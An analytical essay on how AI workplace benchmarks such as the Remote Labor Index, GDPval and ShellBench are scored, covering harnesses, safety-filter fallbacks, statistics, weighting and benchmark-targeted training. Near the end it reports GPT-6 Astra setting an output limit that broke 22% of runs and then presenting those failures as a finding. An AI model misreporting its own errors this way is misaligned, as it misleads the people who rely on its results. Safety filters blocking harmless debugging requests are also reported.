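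The first runs of the Remote Labor Index had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Brand and Burnham report that these runs also had a one-hour limit, for projects that took freelancers 28.9 hours on average. They give other reasons to think that the runs understated the models' abilities. The test machines had little of the relevant software, and models had to use GIMP and FreeCAD because Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on Linux. Another harness steered models towards a separate video generator, Veo 3, whose weaknesses then affected their work. Mazeika and colleagues mention a model that delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, probably a single clip from such a generator.

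By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving models up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional applications and, where necessary, a powerful graphics processor. It had also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would. The first agent revised the work until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. At $150, the budget is about a quarter of the average project's price but three-quarters of the median, so a client wouldn't always save much.

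The Center for AI Safety says the reviewing agent improves results, but it doesn't say by how much or report running an older model in the new setup. The best clue comes from Brand and Burnham, who report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had the extra software and a much longer time limit and still scored only about 4%. Removing the early limits was therefore not enough to produce high scores.

Brand and Burnham also suspect that APEX-Agents understates what models can do. Its harness has 79 tools, many of which wrap standard Python software that models already know how to use. They think models would do better with a coding harness such as Claude Code, but they didn't test this.

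### ShellBench: the same models in five harnesses

Between 7 November and 2 December 2026, Koc and colleagues ran ShellBench's 100 everyday tasks with 19 models, five harnesses and three effort settings. With three attempts at each task and one combination left out, that made 84,600 attempts. These are the pass rates of the five best models. The harness columns average the three effort settings, and the effort columns average the five harnesses:

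| Model | Pi | Claude Code | Codex | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 60.1% | 64.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% | 60.6% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 53.2% | 63.6% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6% | 56.6% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 54.1% | 63.7% | 60.4% | 56.3% |

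GPT-6 Astra leads in Pi and Codex, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads in Claude Code. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks last of the five models at the lowest effort and first at the highest. A company could truthfully announce any of these three as the winner, depending on which results it reported.

Across the 18 models that ran in every harness, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness. Scores had a median range of 47.9 points across models in the same harness and 8.3 points across harnesses for the same model. Among the five best models, the median ranges were 7.9 and 9.6 points, respectively. Koc and colleagues picked those five by their scores, which guarantees that their scores are close together, so this isn't a general rule about strong models. Still, for someone choosing between today's leading models, the harness matters about as much as the model.

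Some models seem to do best in their own developer's harness. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored 10 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Anthropic's Claude Code. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did about equally well in both. Each harness has its own prompts, tools and runtime, so the study can't show which of these caused a difference.

Models with similar pass rates also differed widely in cost. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of its attempts at an estimated $0.19 each, and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% at $1.10.

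### Refusals and substitute models

Sometimes a model other than the one named on a leaderboard gave some of the answers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, safety filters screened every prompt for topics in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the filters flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own applications, including Claude Code, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Testers who connected their own software to the model got a refusal unless they had turned on a fallback to Opus. Claude Code recorded the switch only in its logs, so a tester who didn't check them could credit Fable with Opus's answers.

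Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 with the fallback and again with refusals counted as failures. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, the second method lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Agents' Last Exam separates out the tasks that Fable 5 did without the fallback. Fable passed 22.8% of those, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. With the fallback tasks included, its pass rate was 22.0%. The results without the fallback are better evidence of what the model itself can do, but only on tasks that a safety filter let through. The combined score is more useful to a customer who will have the fallback turned on. A customer without it should count refusals as failures. Evaluators can serve all these readers by publishing both scores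 and the share of refused tasks.

The filters can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later re-released it with a new cybersecurity filter. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that its score on the software suite APEX-SWE dropped from 65.5% to 54.8%. The loss was almost entirely in debugging, where the filter blocked more harmless requests. On APEX-Agents, which has no software engineering, the score fell only from 43.6% to 43.3%. Office suites are therefore less affected by this problem, but suites with many laboratory or clinical tasks might be more affected than office suites. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that the filters on Fable 5.1 blocked fewer harmless requests than those on Fable 5 at launch.

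### The standard error of a pass rate

Scale Labs publishes the Remote Labor Index's pass rates without confidence intervals, but a reader can estimate them. Let $p$ be the model's true pass rate on a large pool of projects like those in the suite. The result $x$ on one randomly chosen project is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$, so its mean is $p$ and its variance is

$$\text{Var}(x)=p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

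If results on different projects are independent, the number of passes over $n$ projects has variance $np(1-p)$. The pass rate is that number divided by $n$, so its variance is $np(1-p)/n^2 = p(1-p)/n$. Taking the square root gives the standard error formula used earlier for GDPval, $\text{SE}=\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

Fable 5 scored 15.8% in July, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for that newer model at high effort. These rates correspond to 38 and 99 of the 240 projects:

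| Model | Pass rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 2.4 points | 11–20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 3.2 points | 35–47% |

The 25-point gap has a standard error of about 4, so chance can't explain it. Some of it could still come from a different harness or budget.

Smaller gaps are much less certain. Opus 4.8 passed 20 projects and GPT-5.5 passed 15. Even if Opus passed every project that GPT-5.5 did, its lead rests on five projects. If each of those were equally likely to favor either model, all five would favor the same one 1 time in 16. The evidence that harness choice affected GPT-5 on this suite is weaker still. Mazeika and colleagues report that it passed 1.7% of projects (four) when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% (two) when it also used a mouse and keyboard.

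### Variation between repeated runs

A model that passes a task once may fail it the next time. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. In groups of three attempts at the same task under the same conditions, it passed at least once in 75.1% of groups and all three times in 48.8%, so 26.3% of groups had mixed results.

If the chance of passing a particular task is $q$ and attempts are independent, three attempts give mixed results with probability $3q(1-q)$. The variance of a single attempt is $q(1-q)$, so its average over all tasks is a third of the 26.3% rate of mixed results, or 0.088. The total variance of a single result is 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. Chance variation between attempts at the same task therefore accounts for a little over a third of the total, and most of the rest comes from some tasks being harder than others. Some of this chance variation may come from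 the automated grader, which can judge the same work differently on different occasions.

With $k$ runs of each of $n$ tasks, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{tasks}}+\frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{k}\right)}$$

For GPT-6 Astra, $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is about 0.147 and $V_{\text{runs}}$ about 0.088. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.8 points with one run per task and 4.2 with three, and more runs can't bring it below 3.8. Running 300 tasks once each would cut it to 2.8. Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two setups on the same tasks, because task difficulty affects both setups.

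Repeated runs also matter to users. The 75.1% is relevant to someone who can check the results and try again, and the 48.8% to someone who wants to leave the assistant unsupervised.

### Who the human professionals are

A comparison with people also depends on who the people are, and matching the freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index is a different achievement from matching GDPval's professionals. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, a little over a year of full-time work, and had earned $23,364 there. The average project's price comes to about $22 per reported hour. GDPval's professionals had an average of 14 years of experience, and Patwardhan and colleagues value their time at US median wages, or about $54 an hour.

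The freelancers could presumably use their own professional software and ask the client questions, which gave them advantages over the models. But the grading may have helped the models, because evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, with a limit of about 20, and could easily miss a fault deep inside a 3D file. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often as the models' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

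A single deliverable may also be an unfair standard. The freelancer's own work is the reference, so people effectively score 100%. But freelancers chose which past projects to sell, and they probably left out their worst work. If a second freelancer did the same project, evaluators might reject some of that work too. A designer could measure this by commissioning second versions of perhaps 50 projects and mixing them in with the models' work. If evaluators accepted 80% of them, the human score to compare with Fable 5.2's 41% would be 80% instead of 100%.

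Models can also be compared with an employer's usual standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) judged models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, by the standards Epoch expects of people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models and found that none met the employee standard. This approach depends on one organisation's expectations rather than on the quality of a single reference.

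### Reported hours and measured hours

Human completion times are often less reliable than they seem. Patwardhan and colleagues write that GDPval's experts reported how long the original work had taken, and that other professionals checked the figures and corrected errors. Brand and Burnham write instead that the experts did the tasks to establish how long they take. Patwardhan and colleagues' paper also gives two different averages for the same 220 tasks, 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in one place and 9.49 hours in another.

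The Remote Labor Index's hours are also self-reported. Brand and Burnham find them somewhat credible because they correlate with the projects' prices, but the same freelancers reported both. The strongest check on self-reported times is the APEX-Agents trial, in which the tasks' creators overestimated completion times by about a quarter. That is only one trial, and the creators were estimating how long new tasks would take, while the freelancers were recalling past projects.

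An error of that size can change a conclusion. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who asks a model for a deliverable, reviews it, and does the work alone if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$T=M+R+(1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the review time, $w$ the model's win rate and $H$ the time the professional would need alone. GPT-5 works about 90 times faster than a person. But a review takes 109 minutes, which the researchers measured with monitoring software, and GPT-5's win rate is only 39%. The expected time is therefore about 360 minutes instead of 404, so the professional works 1.12 times as fast. If the reported 404 minutes were too high by the same proportion as the APEX-Agents estimates, the speedup would be only 1.04.

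### Time horizons

Time-horizon analysis rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, popularised it with tests that consisted mostly of software tasks. One way to write the underlying curve is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person $t$ hours, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of four hours and a $\beta$ of 1, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

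Designers like the method because it gives a number of hours, which anyone can understand, instead of a percentage that only makes sense within one suite. But it only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index's projects by human completion time, models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

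With a slope this small, the horizon has no useful meaning. Suppose a model passes 15.8% of projects of the median length, 11.5 hours. Its horizon is about 2.2 hours if $\beta$ is 1, but about 10 seconds if $\beta$ is 0.2. If $\beta$ is zero, the model's success rate is the same at every length, so it has no horizon.

Each group of projects contains few successes, so a gentle decline in the success rate as projects get longer might not show up in the data. Errors in the freelancers' reported hours would also flatten the slope. But a $\beta$ of 1 would mean success on about 52% of two-hour projects and 3% of 60-hour ones, and 240 projects are enough to detect a drop that steep.

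The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the suite's mix of very different kinds of work. A skilled person can quickly transcribe music or playtest a game, but the models still can't do either. They can, however, finish some digital art and coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours. Task length could still predict difficulty within each kind of work. In GDPval, where most tasks are research and writing, win rates do fall as tasks get longer, which fits this idea.

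A model with a ten-hour horizon on software may therefore fail at an animation task that takes a person one hour. To extend results from coding to another field, a designer needs tasks from that field and evidence that models succeed less often on the longer ones. The Remote Labor Index is too small to provide that evidence for each kind of work. Its 240 projects cover 23 categories, or about ten each, and a 41% pass rate on ten projects has a standard error of 16 points.

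## How the choice of targets changes apparent progress

In February 2026, the top score was 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. A reader could have concluded from GDPval alone that AI had caught up with professionals, or from the Remote Labor Index alone that it could hardly do any of their work.

### Three suites in February 2026

The gap in scores between GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index had little to do with which models were tested on each suite. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on both APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI hadn't yet tested Opus 4.6 on GDPval, but on Artificial Analysis' version of that suite it scored well above GPT-5.2, which had scored 71% on the original. Opus 4.6 would therefore probably have scored over 70% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

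Brand and Burnham attribute the low score on the Remote Labor Index to projects that take people longer and to models being weaker with images and sound than with text. The Center for AI Safety later found that models did no worse on the longer projects, which favors the second explanation. The benchmarks' percentages also measure different things, since GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's and APEX-Agents counts full passes on a rubric.

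Even on one suite, apparent progress depends on the metric. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its GDPval comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" effort setting won 50% and tied 21%. Pro leads by 3 percentage points if ties count as wins and by 10 if they don't. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says performance "more than doubled" from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in one place and "more than tripled" in another. Different treatment of ties could explain the discrepancy, but OpenAI doesn't address it.

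These are the top scores over time, including some from earlier sections:

| Suite | At launch | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | 47.6% (autumn 2025) | 74% (February 2026), 83.0% (March) |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (January 2026) | 30% (February), 49.6% (June) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 4.2% (February 2026), 15.8% (July), 41.3% (November) |
| AutomationBench | 9.9% (April 2026) | 41.4% (September), 53.9% (November) |

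GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval but only 38.9% on JobBench's main set. Li and colleagues also made an easier set for the same occupations, with fewer conflicting sources and no need for web search. Scores on it were 26 to 31 points higher. Since the occupations and scoring method were the same, much of JobBench's difficulty comes from having to search for information and reconcile conflicting sources.

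### The Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3%

| Date | Best system | Score | Projects passed (of 240) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that Fable 5 first scored a pass rate of 16.1% on 218 projects, before US export controls interrupted the test. That rate equals 35 passes, so the later figure of 15.8% implies that Fable 5 passed three of the remaining 22 projects.

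The July results also relied on a better harness, including a reviewing agent and a 24-hour limit, so the jump from 4.2% to 15.8% overstates how much the models improved. The harness can't explain the whole jump, because GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% with similar help, though it had a third of Fable 5's budget.

The model probably accounts for most of the November increase. In the same table as Fable 5.2, Anthropic lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, so the same budget would buy 25% more tokens, which seems too few to more than double the score.

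商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (17 June 2026) quoted Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, which helped create the index, as expecting no rapid improvement. The Fable 5 result, which few people watching the early scores would have predicted, came out less than a month later.

Scores near zero are a poor guide to the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes benchmark scores with the same S-shaped curve as the item response model, but replaces ability with a model's general capability. The slope of the curve is $\alpha S(1-S)$, where $S$ is the score and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's discrimination. This slope is about ten times as large at 41% as at 2.5%, so a capability improvement that adds one point near the bottom would add about ten points near the middle.

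If the logistic curve fits the Remote Labor Index, capability is proportional to the log-odds of the score, $\ln(S/(1-S))$. The log-odds rose by 1.46 between February and July and by slightly less, 1.32, between July and November, although the second rise was more than twice as large in percentage points (25.5 compared with 11.6). GDPval was instead near its maximum by March, so further improvements could add little to its score of 83%.

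### Different rankings in November 2026

Anthropic's November table compares five models on several kinds of work:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutomationBench | 31.4% | 51.4% | 42.5% | 53.9% | 41.4% |
| AA-Briefcase, rubric | 61.5% | 66.1% | 61.2% | 61.8% | 52.0% |
| AA-Briefcase, Elo | 1669 | 1785 | 1800 | 1611 | 1569 |
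| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% | 21.3% | – | 20.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.6% | 74.2% | 67.7% | – | 57.2% |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 44.8% | 73.4% | 64.4% | 72.5% | 71.0% |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads on AutomationBench, and Fable 5.2 leads on most of the other tests. On AA-Briefcase, the leader depends on the metric. Fable 5.2 meets more of the rubric criteria than Opus 5.5, but Opus has the higher Elo rating, which also reflects comparisons of analysis and presentation. Opus's Elo lead is only 15 points, equivalent to winning about 52% of comparisons.

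Gemini 4 Carbon is slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 on the rubric but 189 points behind on Elo, so Opus should win about 75% of their comparisons. A company that only needs the right facts could reasonably choose either model, but one that sends the documents straight to clients has a good reason to prefer Opus.

Measured progress also depends on the test. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, scores rose by 4.6 points on the AA-Briefcase rubric, 8.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 23.4 on the Remote Labor Index and 28.6 on Chartography. Scores tend to move less near the top and bottom of a scale, but this explains only part of the difference between tests. In log-odds, which adjust for that effect, the gain on Chartography is still about six times the gain on the rubric.

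### Thresholds can make steady progress look sudden

The AA-Briefcase rubric score is an average, while a project in the Remote Labor Index either passes or fails. By the formula for full pass rates given earlier, tasks with 20 independent criteria would produce these results:

| Share of criteria met | Full pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97% | 54% |
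| 99% | 82% |

Raising the share of criteria met from 90% to 97% lifts the full pass rate from 12% to 54% and cuts the average number of mistakes per task from 2 to 0.6. The 42-point gain reflects a large improvement for a company that can't use a document with any mistakes, but it exaggerates the benefit for one that checks and corrects every document anyway. At lower scores, the full pass rate understates the benefit for the second company, since going from 80% to 85% of criteria met removes a quarter of the mistakes but adds only 3 points.

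This could help explain why the latest Fable model improved so much more on the Remote Labor Index than on the AA-Briefcase rubric. If each freelance project had 20 independent requirements, increasing the share met from 91.8% to 95.7% would raise the pass rate from 17.9% to 41.3%. The calculation is only an illustration, because the index's evaluators judge each project as a whole.

JobBench's scoring is stricter than averaging across criteria but more lenient than requiring a model to meet all of them. Its tasks average 35.6 criteria, which Li and colleagues group into chains, and a model gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. With three criteria in a chain, the same improvement from 90% to 97% on each criterion would raise the score from 73% to 91%.

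The threshold for passing a task can also change rankings. On the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 fully passed 38.1% of tasks in the Codex harness and 32.8% in their own harness, ALE-Claw. With partial credit, ALE-Claw scored higher, 67.4% to 64.7%. A developer choosing a harness would favor Codex based on full passes and ALE-Claw based on partial credit, though the differences are small enough that chance could account for them.

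### Weighting by tasks or by employment

A suite's total score is a weighted average of its scores in different areas:

$$S=\sum_d w_d s_d$$

where $s_d$ is the model's score in area $d$ and $w_d$ is that area's weight. By default, the weight is usually the area's share of the tasks. In this invented example, most of the tasks involve software but most of the workers do something else:

| Area | Share of tasks | Share of employment | Model A | Model B |
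| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 70% | 15% | 80% | 65% |
| Office support | 20% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Management | 10% | 35% | 40% | 55% |
| **Total, weighted by tasks** | | | **70%** | **63%** |
| **Total, weighted by employment** | | | **51%** | **59%** |

Weighting by employment lowers both scores and puts B ahead, although neither model's answers have changed. The imbalance is realistic, since Wang and colleagues found that management accounted for only 1.4% of the agent benchmark tasks they examined.

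On JobBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9% overall and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.7% when both ran in Claude Code. Sonnet was 12.1 points ahead on arts and media tasks, while Opus was 8.9 points ahead on office and administrative tasks. Moving 5% of the total weight from arts to office work would put Opus almost a point ahead overall. The main set has only 65 tasks, so neither ranking is reliable, but the example shows how easily task weights can change a close result.

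Weighting by employment isn't neutral either. It counts a low-paid worker the same as a highly paid one, and includes many people whose work is mostly physical. A company should use weights that match its own mix of work.

The name of a composite score can also mislead readers about its weights. The Humanities Index from Artificial Analysis averages four tests: office tasks, telecom customer service, reasoning over long documents, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. With equal weights, a 20-point gain in telecom customer service alone raises the index by 5 points.

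### When a test becomes a training target

Once developers publish their scores on a suite, they have a reason to raise them. They can find the tasks their model fails, create similar ones and train on those. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less informative once people try to raise their scores on it.

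Suppose a model scores 30% both on a suite and on comparable work at a company that had no part in designing the suite. After training on tasks that resemble the suite's, it scores 60% on the suite and 40% at the company. The model has improved at the company's work, but only a third as much as on the suite, so the suite's score now overestimates its performance there by 20 points.

Private tasks stop a model from memorising answers, but they might not reveal that its score rose because of training aimed at the public tasks. If both sets have the same format and the same kinds of traps, the training will help with both. Tasks from a different designer or employer are a better check.

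In 2025, OpenAI gave an experimental version of GPT-5 additional training to see whether its GDPval score would improve, and the score rose. The result is useful to developers, but it doesn't by itself show how much the model improved at work outside GDPval.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had received "targeted training for professional environments". From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, scores rose from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench and from 30.5% to 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks, but only from 47.4% to 50.0% on its internal design tasks. These uneven gains are consistent with targeted training but don't prove it caused them, because OpenAI doesn't say what tasks the training used, and general improvements can also affect some kinds of work more than others.

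The clearest evidence comes from cybersecurity, where new tasks appear all the time. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen these flaws before, so it built a version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop. Astra still scored far higher than Sol, which suggests that the original test was better at ranking the models than at measuring their ability to exploit new flaws.

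Sun and colleagues report a similar gap between suites. GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work, but fully passes only 23.3% of the Linux tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Those tasks are longer and more specialised, which could account for most of the difference. Sun and colleagues also suggest that models are trained much more on tasks close to coding than on other professional work. In their results, computational mathematics was among the highest-scoring fields, while scores in education were below 25%.

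If a suite represents the work well, a model that learns to pass it has learned to do the work, so training for the suite isn't necessarily bad. The risk is greatest when the suite covers a narrow part of the job or its grader rewards something other than good work.

### Would a few tests be enough?

Broad suites are expensive, and they might be unnecessary if models that do well on one test also do well on the others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. For benchmarks in different categories it was 0.68, not much lower than the 0.79 for those in the same category. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension approximated scores on 39 benchmarks well. It calls the main remaining pattern, which is typical of Anthropic's Claude models, "Claudiness".

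The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this common dimension. It now combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimates their relative difficulty from models tested on several of them. The index can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if they have few tests in common. Developers can also save testing effort by estimating a new model's general capability from a few benchmarks and using that estimate to predict its scores on the rest.

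Some of the agreement comes from comparing very different models. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Differences in model size also raise them. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between puzzle sets, which fell to 0.48 after removing the effect of model size. The common factor is less helpful to buyers, who usually choose between recent models of similar quality.

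If scores follow a normal distribution, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.73 still rank about 23% of model pairs in opposite orders. The models in these pairs tend to have similar scores.

Whether GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1 appears more capable depends on the benchmark. Astra leads by 10 points on AutomationBench and 26 on Chartography, while Fable 5.1 leads by 9.5 points on the AA-Briefcase rubric and 8.4 on Humanity's Last Exam. A single measure of general capability cannot explain why each model leads on some benchmarks, though differences in harness might account for some of the gaps.

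The gap between two older models changed even more from one benchmark to the other. When APEX-Agents launched, Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 23.0%. On JobBench, where both ran in the OpenCode harness, GPT-5.2 scored 30.5% and Gemini 3 Flash about 11%. Gemini 3 Flash also graded APEX-Agents, so bias might have raised its score there, but bias is unlikely to explain such a large change.

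The common factor also can't show how hard a new kind of work is. In Epoch AI's formula, two benchmarks can rank every model identically and still differ so much in difficulty that the same model scores 70% on one and 4% on the other. Someone has to test at least a few models on freelance projects to learn how hard those projects are. The factor also covers only the abilities that existing benchmarks test. If none of them involves transcribing music, the index can't show that models are bad at it.

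A few inexpensive tests are enough to tell whether AI is improving in general, or whether a new model is much better than one from two years ago. They aren't enough to choose between the leading models for a particular job or to estimate how often a model will do that job acceptably. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for some fields, which help with choosing a model, but it warns that they can't be used to compare long-term progress between fields.

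### What a high score implies for jobs

People who build and study these suites disagree about what a high score would mean for workers. In one of the strongest claims, Sun and colleagues say models that eventually saturate tests like theirs will be good enough for industrial adoption. The Center for AI Safety believes the trend on the Remote Labor Index "directly captures" how quickly AI is automating remote work.

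OpenAI interprets GDPval more cautiously. It expects models to take over routine, well-specified tasks and leave people more time for creative work and judgement, because a job usually involves more than a list of tasks could capture. It also notes that a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding to write a legal brief. GDPval tasks start after someone has made that decision.

Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change how people work rather than replace them. Workers would do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Li and colleagues advise against using JobBench to decide whether AI can replace workers.

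The evidence so far better supports the cautious readings. GDPval's public tasks match only about 14% of the task statements for its occupations. If every listed task took equal time and a model did all the matching ones perfectly, a worker would get 1.16 times as much done. If checking the results took a quarter of the time the tasks originally took, the worker would get 1.12 times as much done. A model that good could probably help with many of the other tasks too, but the suite provides no direct evidence about them.

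It is even harder to infer effects on jobs from a partial score. In Epoch AI's test on its own work, the best models met 65% of the criteria, but Hong and colleagues say that the work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Someone who understood the experiment would have had to catch that mistake, so the model's help would have saved less time than the score suggests.

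Once a model is reliable enough at a task, employers can quickly hand the task over to it. Epoch AI now partly automates making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Hong and colleagues removed that task from their test, so the score on the remaining tasks understates how much of the work models can do.

Workers can be affected even when scores are low. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang's study of 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one.

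All of this happened while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was below 5%. Even if a model can't finish a whole project, clients can use it to do part of the work themselves and hire fewer people. The index also excludes content writing and leans towards multimedia, so it may not cover the work that AI affected first. Demand can also grow for some kinds of work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that finding, and demand could still be falling in other categories. An automation rate of 41% therefore can't be converted into a share of freelancers who will lose their work.
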